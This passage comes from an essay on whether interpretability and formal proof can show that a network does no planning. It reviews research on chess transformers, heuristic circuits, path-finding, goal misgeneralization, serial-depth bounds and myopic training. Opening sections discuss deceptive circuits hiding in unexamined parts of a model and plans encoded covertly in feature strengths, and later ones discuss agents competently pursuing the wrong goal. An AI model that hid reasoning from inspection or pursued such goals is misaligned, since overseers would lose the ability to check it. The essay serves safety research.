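In response to Nanda's doubts about ruling out a deceptive circuit, some people have argued that researchers needn't understand a whole network if they can discard the part they don't understand. They could build a working model from, say, the 99.9% they understand. If that model were still good enough to do research or supervise other models, nobody would have to prove that the discarded part was harmless. But the discarded part could matter a great deal, since 0.1% of a model with 27 billion parameters is 27 million parameters, enough for about 20 copies of the Sokoban network.

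Sceptics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can get close to 99.9%. By one 2025 estimate, the best explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a network they were meant to explain.

A more fundamental objection is that an autoencoder's reconstruction may itself contain information that researchers haven't examined. When they run a model on the reconstruction, they keep the exact strength of every feature, but a feature's label usually describes only what makes it active. If a strength between 0 and 1 can take 200 distinguishable values, it can carry about 7.6 bits, and six bits are enough to specify one of the 64 squares on a chessboard. A feature accurately labelled "the king is exposed" could therefore also encode, in its exact strength, the square to which a rook will move two turns later, and the reconstruction would preserve that plan.

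Researchers could test understanding more strictly by replacing each feature's strength with the value its written description predicts. This would remove any information missing from the descriptions, and the drop in performance would show how much the model relied on that information. If the drop were small, the claim to understand 99.9% of the model would be much more believable.

Even then, people might understand each part without noticing what the parts do together. Someone who checked the Sokoban network's kernels one at a time could reasonably describe each as a simple local heuristic and keep them all in the reduced model, which would still search for a route.

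## Planning compressed into heuristics

Even if researchers avoid that mistake and correctly find that a network contains no search, the network could still choose the actions a search would have chosen, because training can reproduce a search's conclusions without its steps. How useful that finding is then depends on how such a network behaves, especially in situations unlike its training data.

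### From a search to a single pass

Amortized planning moves the cost of a search from the moment of decision to the period of training:

1. A search program takes a situation $s$, follows the possible continuations of each action $a$, and returns a value $Q(s,a)$, such as the chance of winning.
2. Researchers record these values for a very large number of situations.
3. They train a network with parameters $\theta$ to predict the values from the situation and the action alone.
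4. In a new situation, they choose the action with the highest predicted value, $\arg\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)$.

The training data contain the search's conclusions but none of the lines it examined. The network might predict those conclusions by recognizing patterns, running a smaller search of its own, or both.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how far a network can compress chess planning into heuristics. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion values, which one copy of Stockfish would take about 24 years to compute. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the values.

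The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorized its way there, because almost every game soon reaches positions that the training data don't contain. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, of which only 1.33% started from a position in the training data. But it was clearly weaker than the search it had learned from:

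| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 270M transformer | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |

Compression can lose information needed to finish a won game. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves until mate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. Mate in three and mate in five therefore had the same training target. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and could draw or even lose. For games on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99%, so the 2895 rating includes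 some help from search in positions that were already won. The network also receives only the current position, so it can't plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

Ruoss and colleagues describe their chess player as searchless because no program around the network explores future positions. The network may still search internally. With the number of parameters held fixed, a small version solved 55% of puzzles with 2 layers, 80% with 8 and 81% with 16. They note that extra layers could let a transformer carry out more steps of a search, though extra layers would help many other kinds of computation too. A program outside the network also does some of the comparing. It runs the network once for each legal move (about 30 times) and picks the move with the best score.

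Leela's network learns from search too, but the network itself guides that search. Sandmann and colleagues describe the training loop. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to decide which continuations to visit. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}.$$

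The better network then guides another round of games, whose searches provide new training data. Leela's network is therefore a product of amortized planning, yet it looks ahead internally. Researchers can't tell whether a network plans just from knowing that it was trained to imitate a search.

Much of what Leela computes does look like heuristics. Sandmann and colleagues read out the top-ranked move at each layer in a puzzle that Leela solves. The top move was a greedy capture at an early layer and a check at the ninth, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only in the final output. In a tournament between layers, layer 10's moves earned a rating of 1082, compared with 2268 for the whole network.

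### Skills made of many small rules

Researchers have found clearer cases of networks that replace an algorithm with a collection of rules. Most people subtract large numbers with an algorithm, working digit by digit and borrowing where necessary. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, it traces most of the computation to about 200 neurons in each of 16 later layers.

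Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One activates on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others activate when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. No single rule picks out 158, but their combined effect gives it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules.

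They then ablated all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. Several rules support each answer, so the model often still answers correctly without one type. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, ablating just 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. This makes it unlikely that a separate algorithm was producing the answers, at least in that model. However, the researchers chose the types of rule by eye, and a number such as 226 is a single token in these models, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn.

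Othello-GPT seems to work in a similar way. Its internal board is accurate, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin, JackS and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the model computes the board from many local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player moves on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors.

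Some of the network's neurons also detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in just three layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Ablating a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, which is consistent with many rules each contributing a little. These results don't rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

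A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* questioned whether "heuristics" and "algorithm" are alternatives. A program that checks for legal moves runs many local tests in sequence. If a parallel machine ran them all at once, they would look like many unrelated rules to an observer. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. In Othello it could, because all 1,036 patterns follow from the rule that a move must trap a line of opposing discs. The Sokoban network's kernels are a similar case in a network that plans.

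Neither arithmetic nor listing legal moves requires thinking ahead, so these studies are only indirect evidence about planning. They show that good performance on a task with a well-known algorithm is weak evidence that a network uses that algorithm.

### Paths read from a stored table

Finding a route through a graph comes closer to planning. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a fixed set of nodes joined by one-way links. Each training example contained a start, a target and a valid route between them. The models then had to write routes for new pairs of starts and targets, one node at a time.

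Two tables are enough to do this. The adjacency table $A$ records which nodes each node links to, and the reachability table $R$ records which nodes can eventually reach each target. From node $i$, a traveller heading for target $t$ can choose any node $k$ for which $A_{i,k} = 1$ and $R_{t,k} = 1$, and repeat until the route reaches $t$. Wang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store both tables in its weights. In a simplified version of the trained network, the probability of choosing $k$ next is

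$$P(k \mid i, t) = \mathrm{softmax}_k\left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right),$$

where training makes $W^M$ resemble the adjacency table and $W^V$ resemble the reachability table.

The second table is incomplete, because the network doesn't learn that $k$ can reach $t$ unless $k$ appeared after the start of a training route that ended at $t$. Suppose the training routes are A→B→C, C→D→E and A→X→Y, and the task is to find a route from A to E. The correct first step is B, but neither B nor X appeared on a route ending at E, so nothing the network learned favors B over X. A search would find the route by joining the first two training routes. In the experiments, accuracy fell significantly on pairs connected only by joining pieces of different training routes.

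Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained networks of this kind to flag their own mistakes. They added training examples in which a valid partial route is followed by a step along a link that doesn't exist, then a special "abort" token. The networks learned to produce this token after a bad step but were not trained to produce the bad step itself.

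Noticing a bad step takes a different calculation from choosing a good one. The network has to compare the current node with the previous one, and it can't do so by giving each node a separate score and adding the two. Suppose the links $p \to i$ and $p' \to i'$ exist, but $p \to i'$ and $p' \to i$ don't. For any scores $f$ and $g$,

$$[f(p) + g(i)] + [f(p') + g(i')] = [f(p) + g(i')] + [f(p') + g(i)].$$

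The valid pair and the invalid pair have the same total, so no threshold on that total can separate them. The network needs a non-linear step, and Feng and colleagues found that the MLP supplies it. After a bad step, the networks gave the abort token a probability of about 99%. That probability fell to 0.8% when the researchers stopped both attention heads from reading the previous node, and to 0.1% when they replaced the previous node with one that made the step valid. The trained signal therefore depends on whether the latest link exists, which the network can check without working out the rest of the route.

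### Is reading the table planning?

An entry in the reachability table is information about the future, since it records whether a traveller at $k$ can still get to $t$. It is a simple, yes-or-no case of the values the chess transformer learns, which estimate how likely a position is to lead to a win. There are too many chess positions to store an entry for each, so the chess network has to generalize.

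Whether a network that reads such a table is planning depends on the definition:

| Definition of planning | Does the network plan? |
|---|---|
| Producing a valid route to a goal (Wang and colleagues) | Yes |
| Representing a later token in a way that causes both that token and a context leading to it (Hanna and Ameisen) | Probably, since the representation of the target affects each step towards it, although the prompt supplies the target |
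| Look-ahead, meaning representing and using the future along a line of action | Doubtful, because the network scores the next node without representing the nodes between it and the target |
| Searching possible outputs for a high score on an explicit objective (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Debatable, because the network scores every possible next node, but any classifier scores its possible answers |
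| Forming plans and evaluating them by predicting their consequences (Bush and colleagues) | No, because the network looks the consequences up |

A certificate that this network does no look-ahead could therefore be true, even though the network reliably reaches its targets on familiar routes. The certificate would be of little use to someone worried about where the network ends up, but more useful to someone who wanted to know whether the network could find a route that its training examples didn't cover.

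### Pursuing the wrong goal without searching

*Malign generalization without internal search* argues that looking for search misses part of the danger. Its example is an agent that learns to land a spacecraft on a pad that is always red during training. The agent could follow three rules: steer left if red ground is to the left, right if it is to the right, and down if it is directly below. In a place with a blue pad and a red crater, it would fly competently to the crater. No test for search would flag this agent, because it never compares possible futures.

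The 2019 definition of an optimizer excludes such agents because, as *Selection vs Control* points out, it covers selection and leaves out control.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training can permit this kind of failure whatever goes on inside the agent. Their example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze but could learn to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. Let $\alpha$ be the share of mazes in which the two goals conflict during training, and $\beta$ the share after training. Scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that goes to the corner can lose more than $C$ in a maze where the goals conflict.

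An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ on average during training, so training that stops within $\alpha$ of the best possible score may produce such an agent. After training, it can lose more than $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\beta = 90\%$ and $C = 0.5$, the loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards. The proof depends only on what the agent does, so it applies to both a planner and a lookup table. It shows that the failure is possible but doesn't give its probability. The researchers also observed the failure in experiments with standard training. It was less common when training kept generating mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score.

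Trained agents can also have surprisingly consistent goals in situations they have never seen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second round of training on another object. The researchers tested every agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

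$$P(\text{A over B}) = \sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs left out of the fitting. Nothing in training required this consistency. Preferences from the first round also often survived the second.

Brown and Young did not test whether the agents search, so their result doesn't show that rules alone produced the consistent behaviour. It does show that researchers can measure an agent's goals without knowing whether it searches. Researchers can also sometimes find goals inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 channels in another maze-solving network track the location of the cheese, and that changing a single activation could redirect the network.

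The main objection is that rules like the lander's are too crude to do serious harm. In the discussion of *Malign generalization without internal search*, Evan Hubinger accepted that simple agents can fail in this way but thought capabilities robust enough to be dangerous probably need optimization, though he stressed that he was uncertain. Another commenter granted that a huge lookup table could do anything in principle but doubted it could compete with search, since evolution gave humans the ability to search over actions.

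The post's answer is that an agent could use fixed rules to choose among very capable subroutines. But some of the post's examples, such as computing the fastest route to Paris, involve search, so a certificate covering the whole network would rule them out. The chess transformer would be better evidence that a network can be highly capable without search if it doesn't search internally, but nobody has established that.

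### Unfamiliar problems and extra thinking

If Hubinger is right, networks without search should do noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this with another 270-million-parameter network, which they trained to copy Stockfish's best moves. They removed every training position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

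The network did well on puzzles of the removed kind, completely solving 54.7% of them, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. It did worse on boards with up to 15 knights, where it still made legal moves 90% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time.

Whole games gave a more useful comparison because the researchers could play the network against weakened versions of Stockfish, a program that searches. In standard chess, the network rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces but keeps the aim of the game, it rated 124 points below the same opponent. This is good evidence that unfamiliar positions hurt the network more than they hurt a search program. But against the people and bots on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost identical (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that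 humans also depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings.

The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and finished last in the tournament. This is weaker evidence about search than it seems, because the opposing engine had been programmed with Horde's rules and the network had no way to detect that the aim had changed.

Compression seems to hurt performance on unfamiliar problems, but by widely varying amounts. The path-finding networks had trouble whenever they had to join two known routes, while the chess network lost only a few points on puzzles with extra queens. None of these studies shows that a network without search would be harmless in a new situation. An agent can also keep its skills but stop pursuing its intended goal, as the mouse in the maze does.

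A network without search should also gain little from extra time. If it maps a position to a move in one pass, it does the same amount of computation however long it has. The Sokoban agents, by contrast, solved more levels when researchers made them wait. But a simple program around a network can supply the missing search. Adding 400 simulations of tree search raised Leela's rating by 566 points and AlphaZero's by 693.

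Even a crude retry loop can improve a network's results. Feng and colleagues ran their path-finding networks inside a program that discarded any attempt containing the abort token and started again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the program can detect a success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^K$. On graphs, the larger networks with the abort signal returned valid routes 98.9% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for networks without it. Together, the network and the program generate candidates and reject bad ones. This is a simple form of search even if the network only does table lookups, and a certificate about the network alone would not cover it.

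The gain from such a loop depends on which mistakes it can detect. In mazes, retrying reduced the share of routes that went through a wall from 22.5% to 13.7%. But 20% to 23% of routes still ended in the wrong place, because neither the abort signal nor the program checked where they ended.

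## What can be proved about a network

Feng and colleagues measured how often their path-finding networks made errors on a sample of graphs and mazes. Most evidence about planning likewise comes from running a network on only some inputs. A proof can cover every input in its scope, including untested ones, so it seems the natural way to support a universal claim such as "this network does not plan". Networks suit proof in one respect, because researchers can read all the weights and the output follows from them by arithmetic. But several theorems limit what researchers can expect to prove.

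### Obstacles to checking a whole network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are neurons that output $\max(0, x)$. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The properties that Katz and colleagues verify are linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). An example would be "whenever the first input is above 10, the first output is below 3".

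The difficulty comes from the bend in each neuron's response, where it switches between inactive (outputting zero) and active (passing its input on). If researchers know which neurons are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible patterns of active and inactive neurons.

There are similar theorems about circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the problem of finding circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, some of them even when an approximate answer is enough, though more modest versions are tractable. These results matter more for showing that a network does no planning than for showing that it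 does, because a lucky guess can find a planning circuit but can't rule one out.

Even a correct circuit may not be enough to determine what a network is doing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of trained MLPs by either choosing an algorithm and searching for where the network could be running it, or finding a circuit and then asking what it computed. They found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. Some of these explanations were incompatible, because they attributed different algorithms to the same network or put the same algorithm in different places. The result depends on the causal tests used, and stricter tests might rule out some of the explanations.

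Claims about planning could be especially hard to prove. Suppose an activation in a chess network is high exactly when a rook will be able to give checkmate on h4 after the opponent's reply. The present position determines whether that is true, so the activation also detects a pattern in the present position. Researchers could disagree about whether it is look-ahead or a heuristic, and measuring that activation alone would not settle the question. They would have to find out how the network computes it, for instance whether it first represents the opponent's reply.

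### Why hardness theorems don't settle a particular case

NP-completeness describes how the hardest cases in an infinite family of networks and properties become more difficult as they get larger. Checking one property of one trained network is a single case, which may be easy. Sudoku is also NP-complete when the grid can be any size, but people can solve the standard 9-by-9 puzzle by hand.

In the same paper as their hardness theorem, Katz and colleagues also proved several properties of ACAS Xu, a family of 45 real networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They used an algorithm called Reluplex, which first ignores the bends and solves only the linear part of the problem. It then works out bounds on each neuron's input. If a neuron's input always lies between 2 and 5, for example, that neuron is always active, and the algorithm never has to consider the other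 case. It considers both cases only for neurons that the bounds leave undecided, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that it often doesn't have to do so at all.

The same reasoning applies to circuit discovery. Jenner and colleagues found the most important attention head in Leela by patching heads one at a time, although no theorem guaranteed that this would work. But their success doesn't show that the next case will be easy. Qwen3-32B has more than 5,000 times as many MLP neurons as an ACAS Xu network has ReLUs, and nobody knows in advance whether a given property of such a model has a short proof. Someone could also use cryptography to build a system with properties that no efficient inspection can detect.

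### What a fixed number of layers rules out

One kind of proof avoids most of these problems because it depends on the architecture rather than the trained weights. It starts from the limit on how many sequential steps a transformer can perform in one forward pass.

Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits in a different sense, networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. It measures how many steps have to happen in sequence, however many processors work in parallel. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes earlier proofs that a circuit can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. For an input of $n$ tokens, the circuit's depth is either constant or grows no faster than $\log n$, depending on the assumptions.

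Under widely believed conjectures, circuits this shallow can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. One problem they can't solve is planning to maximize expected reward in a Markov decision process, where actions have uncertain results. If the conjectures are true, no single transformer can solve arbitrarily large problems of this kind in one pass.

The result concerns problems that grow without limit, and it doesn't establish the size at which a given network starts to fail. A network could still solve small problems exactly and find good solutions to most large ones.

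A network can plan further ahead than the number of sequential steps it can take. Suppose each node in a graph has one outgoing link, and the task is to find where a path leads. In the first round, the network combines each node's link with its neighbour's link to make a two-step jump, for all nodes in parallel. In the second round, it combines pairs of these jumps into four-step jumps. After $r$ rounds, it has computed where the path from each node leads after $2^r$ steps, so ten rounds are enough for a path of 1,024 steps.

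Counting can also replace sequential simulation. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that adds balls to a bag and removes them. If the agent can only add a colour that is absent and remove one that is present, a network can tell whether the bag contains a red ball by comparing how many times the agent has added and removed red. In planning domains where every action changes each fact it affects, they prove that transformers can learn to check plans longer than those in their training data. In some other domains, where the answer may depend on the last action that affected a fact, they expect transformers to fail on longer plans. These theorems describe what an idealized training process can produce, so they don't show what any particular network has learned.

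### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the depth of actual models. They count only the steps between points that people can read, such as written tokens, and call the result opaque serial depth. Multiplying four inputs by their weights takes one step, since all four multiplications can happen at once. Adding the four products takes two more, because each gate adds only two numbers. A small MLP with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of at most 9. The upper bounds for Gemma 3 range from 4,490 for the 1B model to 11,662 for the 27B model.

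Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different gates and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the number of activations at each position, and $S$ is the number of positions. With 60 layers, 4,096 activations per position and 131,072 positions, the depth is about $60 \times 82 = 4{,}920$. Making the model wider or its input longer adds little to the depth, because $d$ and $S$ appear in the formula only as logarithms.

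For a network with Leela's dimensions (15 layers, 768 activations and 64 squares), the formula gives a depth of roughly 900. Cruz found signs that Leela looks ahead as far as the seventh move, so that depth is apparently enough for some planning. A language model with a depth of several thousand has more than enough. These depths are upper bounds on the number of elementary arithmetic steps, so they can rule out very long chains of reasoning within a pass but not short plans.

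### The Depth Ceiling

The theoretical limits leave a lot of room, so it matters how much of it trained models use. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) measured this with a task that has no obvious shortcut. Each problem is a star-shaped graph, in which $k$ branches of equal length $m$ lead away from a central node. The model is given the links in random order and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the path from the centre to that end. All the branches look the same from the centre, so the model has to connect the whole path before it answers.

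Random guessing succeeds with probability $1/k$, so they rescaled accuracy to make guessing score 0 and perfect performance score 1:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

Each model trained on one branch length at a time and received only the right answer, with no intermediate steps. A model counted as planning at a given length if it did clearly better than chance for at least one number of branches.

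| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with written reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

Fine-tuned models often dropped from near-perfect accuracy at one length to chance at the next. Much larger models handled more branches easily but gained only a few steps of depth. The study doesn't cover the more capable models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.4.

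Xu, Jettkant and Ruis conclude that models have trouble discovering the strategy when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. The architecture doesn't seem to be the limit. Increasing the small transformer from 8 layers to 32 didn't help at all. Models that had learned five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six-step problems never got beyond guessing. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers planned at least 15 steps ahead in one pass after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems.

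Other kinds of training can raise this limit. The small transformer learned to write out its reasoning, and after the written steps were gradually removed, it solved six-step problems with two branches in a single pass. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers to predict several upcoming tokens at once. On star graphs with two paths of five nodes each, ordinary training never did better than guessing, while predicting one extra token gave 100% accuracy with enough data. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven tokens predicted at once. Leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use this kind of training.

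The measured ceilings are useful evidence about models with a known training history. They are a poor basis for a proof, because different training data or a different objective could raise the ceiling for the same architecture.

### Written text and loops

A model can get around even a strict bound on one forward pass by writing text, because each written token carries the result of the last layer back to the first. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 steps for one forward pass but about 117 million for a chain of 10,000 reasoning tokens.

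Written reasoning helped the small transformer learn to solve 20-step star-graph problems, the longest that Xu, Jettkant and Ruis tried, in only 20 training updates.

A loop around a network has the same effect. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, put small transformers in a loop with an external memory. In each pass, the transformer reads one instruction, writes new instructions to the memory and selects the next one to read. The system solved more than 99% of unseen problems in two standard planning puzzles. Another version searched mazes depth-first and solved the Tower of Hanoi with as many as 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The transformer only had to learn the individual steps of a planning algorithm, so an analysis of one pass could correctly find almost no planning.

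People can at least read the text that passes through these loops, but there is no such text when a model feeds its activations back into itself. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained a transformer to do this several times before choosing a token, and its accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of blank tokens instead didn't help, so the improvement wasn't simply due to having more positions at which to compute. But the researchers also trained the fed-back activations to predict future tokens, which may explain part of the gain.

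The bound on depth can depend heavily on which steps count as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a block of text by revising all of it repeatedly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a bound of 608,016 if people can't interpret the intermediate versions and 23,571 if they can. The corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model has a bound of 21,235. The figure of 608,016 assumes the maximum of 48 revisions, while the model usually needs 12 to 16.

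As of November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues had found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000 by their measure. Running the same layers in a loop multiplies a model's depth by the number of loops. If the model can store activations in a lasting memory and process them again later, the architecture sets no limit on depth. Outsiders often don't know whether a commercial model uses loops or such a memory. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the company hasn't published their architecture.

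### Training a model not to prepare for later tokens

Developers can try to train a network in a way that doesn't favor computing things for later use, instead of limiting what the network can compute. Ordinary training does favor this in a language model, even though the model predicts one token at a time. The model's activations at one token are available at later tokens, so training adjusts the weights to make those activations useful there as well.

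Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate the two incentives. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the model's weights used at position $i$. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\; \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the current position, while those with $j > i$ change the computation at position $i$ to improve a later prediction. Myopic training removes the terms with $j > i$. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to improve later predictions.

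The difference in performance is the myopia gap:

$$\text{myopia gap} = \ell(\text{best myopic model}) - \ell(\text{best ordinary model}).$$

A large gap means preparing for later tokens helps a lot. If the gap is small, a model can do nearly as well with "breadcrumbs", features it computes for the current prediction that happen to be useful later.

Wu and colleagues first tested an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number, and it occasionally has to output a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten numbers. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating ten at once, and ordinary training produced models that did this. Their losses were between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models' losses were about 1 or higher, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model prepared the sines even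 when it had to output the sum only 1% of the time, so about 90% of them were never used.

Natural language gave a much smaller gap. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small from scratch on 4.6 million short texts:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens' activations | 5.33 |

The gap is 0.12, whereas removing access to the past altogether raises the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In a further test, a second model was trained to predict only the current token while reading the ordinary model's earlier activations. This improved the loss by only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens apparently did little to worsen the ordinary model's prediction of the current one. But the gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the paper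 describes it as no longer negligible in the largest. Those models were fine-tuned from ordinary checkpoints on sequences of 64 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about preparation over longer distances.

### What a myopic model could still plan

Myopic training removes a reason to prepare for later tokens, but a model can also plan to predict the current one. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model represents "accountant" before it writes "an". This immediately reduces its loss on "an", so myopic training rewards it. Myopic training also rewards looking ahead in a chess network that learns to predict the best move, because it improves the network's current prediction. People plan what they write, so predicting their next word well may require a model to work out how the sentence will continue.

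Myopic training should more strongly discourage storing something like the rhyme that Gemma 3 27B stores at a line break. The rhyme helps little in predicting the first word of the next line, so the model probably stores it mainly for later predictions. The models that look back at the rhyming word when producing a rhyme seem not to store the rhyme in advance.

A small myopia gap isn't evidence that an ordinary model doesn't prepare for later tokens, either. The gap compares the best models of two kinds, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, it reveals little about any specific model. A model could use much of its capacity on later tokens, lose accuracy on the current one, and end up with the same total loss as a model that never prepares. Their proof that myopic training leads to a myopic model also assumes that the loss has a single global minimum and no other local minima, which isn't true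 of real networks. Developers would also have to preserve myopia after pretraining, because using reinforcement learning to reward whole answers would again reward computation at one token for its effect on later ones.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Limits on depth and on training don't show what a finished network has learned. Compact proofs start from the finished weights and use interpretability to make a proof short enough to carry out. In the general method, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes, researchers write a program $V(\theta, E)$ that takes a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$ of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation tends to give a bound too low to be useful or a proof that takes too long.

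In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate one-layer transformers without MLPs are, after training them to output the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every input always proves its accuracy. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs.

A simplified example shows how an explanation shortens the proof. Suppose the network has one attention head, which attends most to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. If its attention score for any number is at least 5 higher than for any smaller number, the share of attention on the largest is at least

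$$\frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-5}} \approx 0.98.$$

Suppose also that attending only to the largest number would put the right answer ahead of every other answer by at least 10 points, and that attending only to another number would put it behind by at most 30. It then wins by at least $0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 30 = 9.2$ points on every list. To prove this, researchers need to check only 64 attention scores and a table of 4,096 output scores.

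Real weights don't follow such a pattern exactly, and the proof has to account for the leftover terms. If 100 of these terms can each change the result by 0.1 points, the proof has to cover the case where they all push the wrong way. Their total of 10 points exceeds the margin of 9.2, although independent errors of this size would typically add up to about 1. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors with no recognizable structure as a key obstacle. They suggest replacing the worst-case guarantee with a typical-case estimate, which is close to what ARC is trying to develop.

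They found preliminary evidence that understanding a network better makes proofs about it shorter, but said their proofs hadn't led to qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-up papers from 2024 and 2025, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the related goal of discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees. No published compact proof appears to cover anything close to a working language model.

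### Can "no planning" be a theorem?

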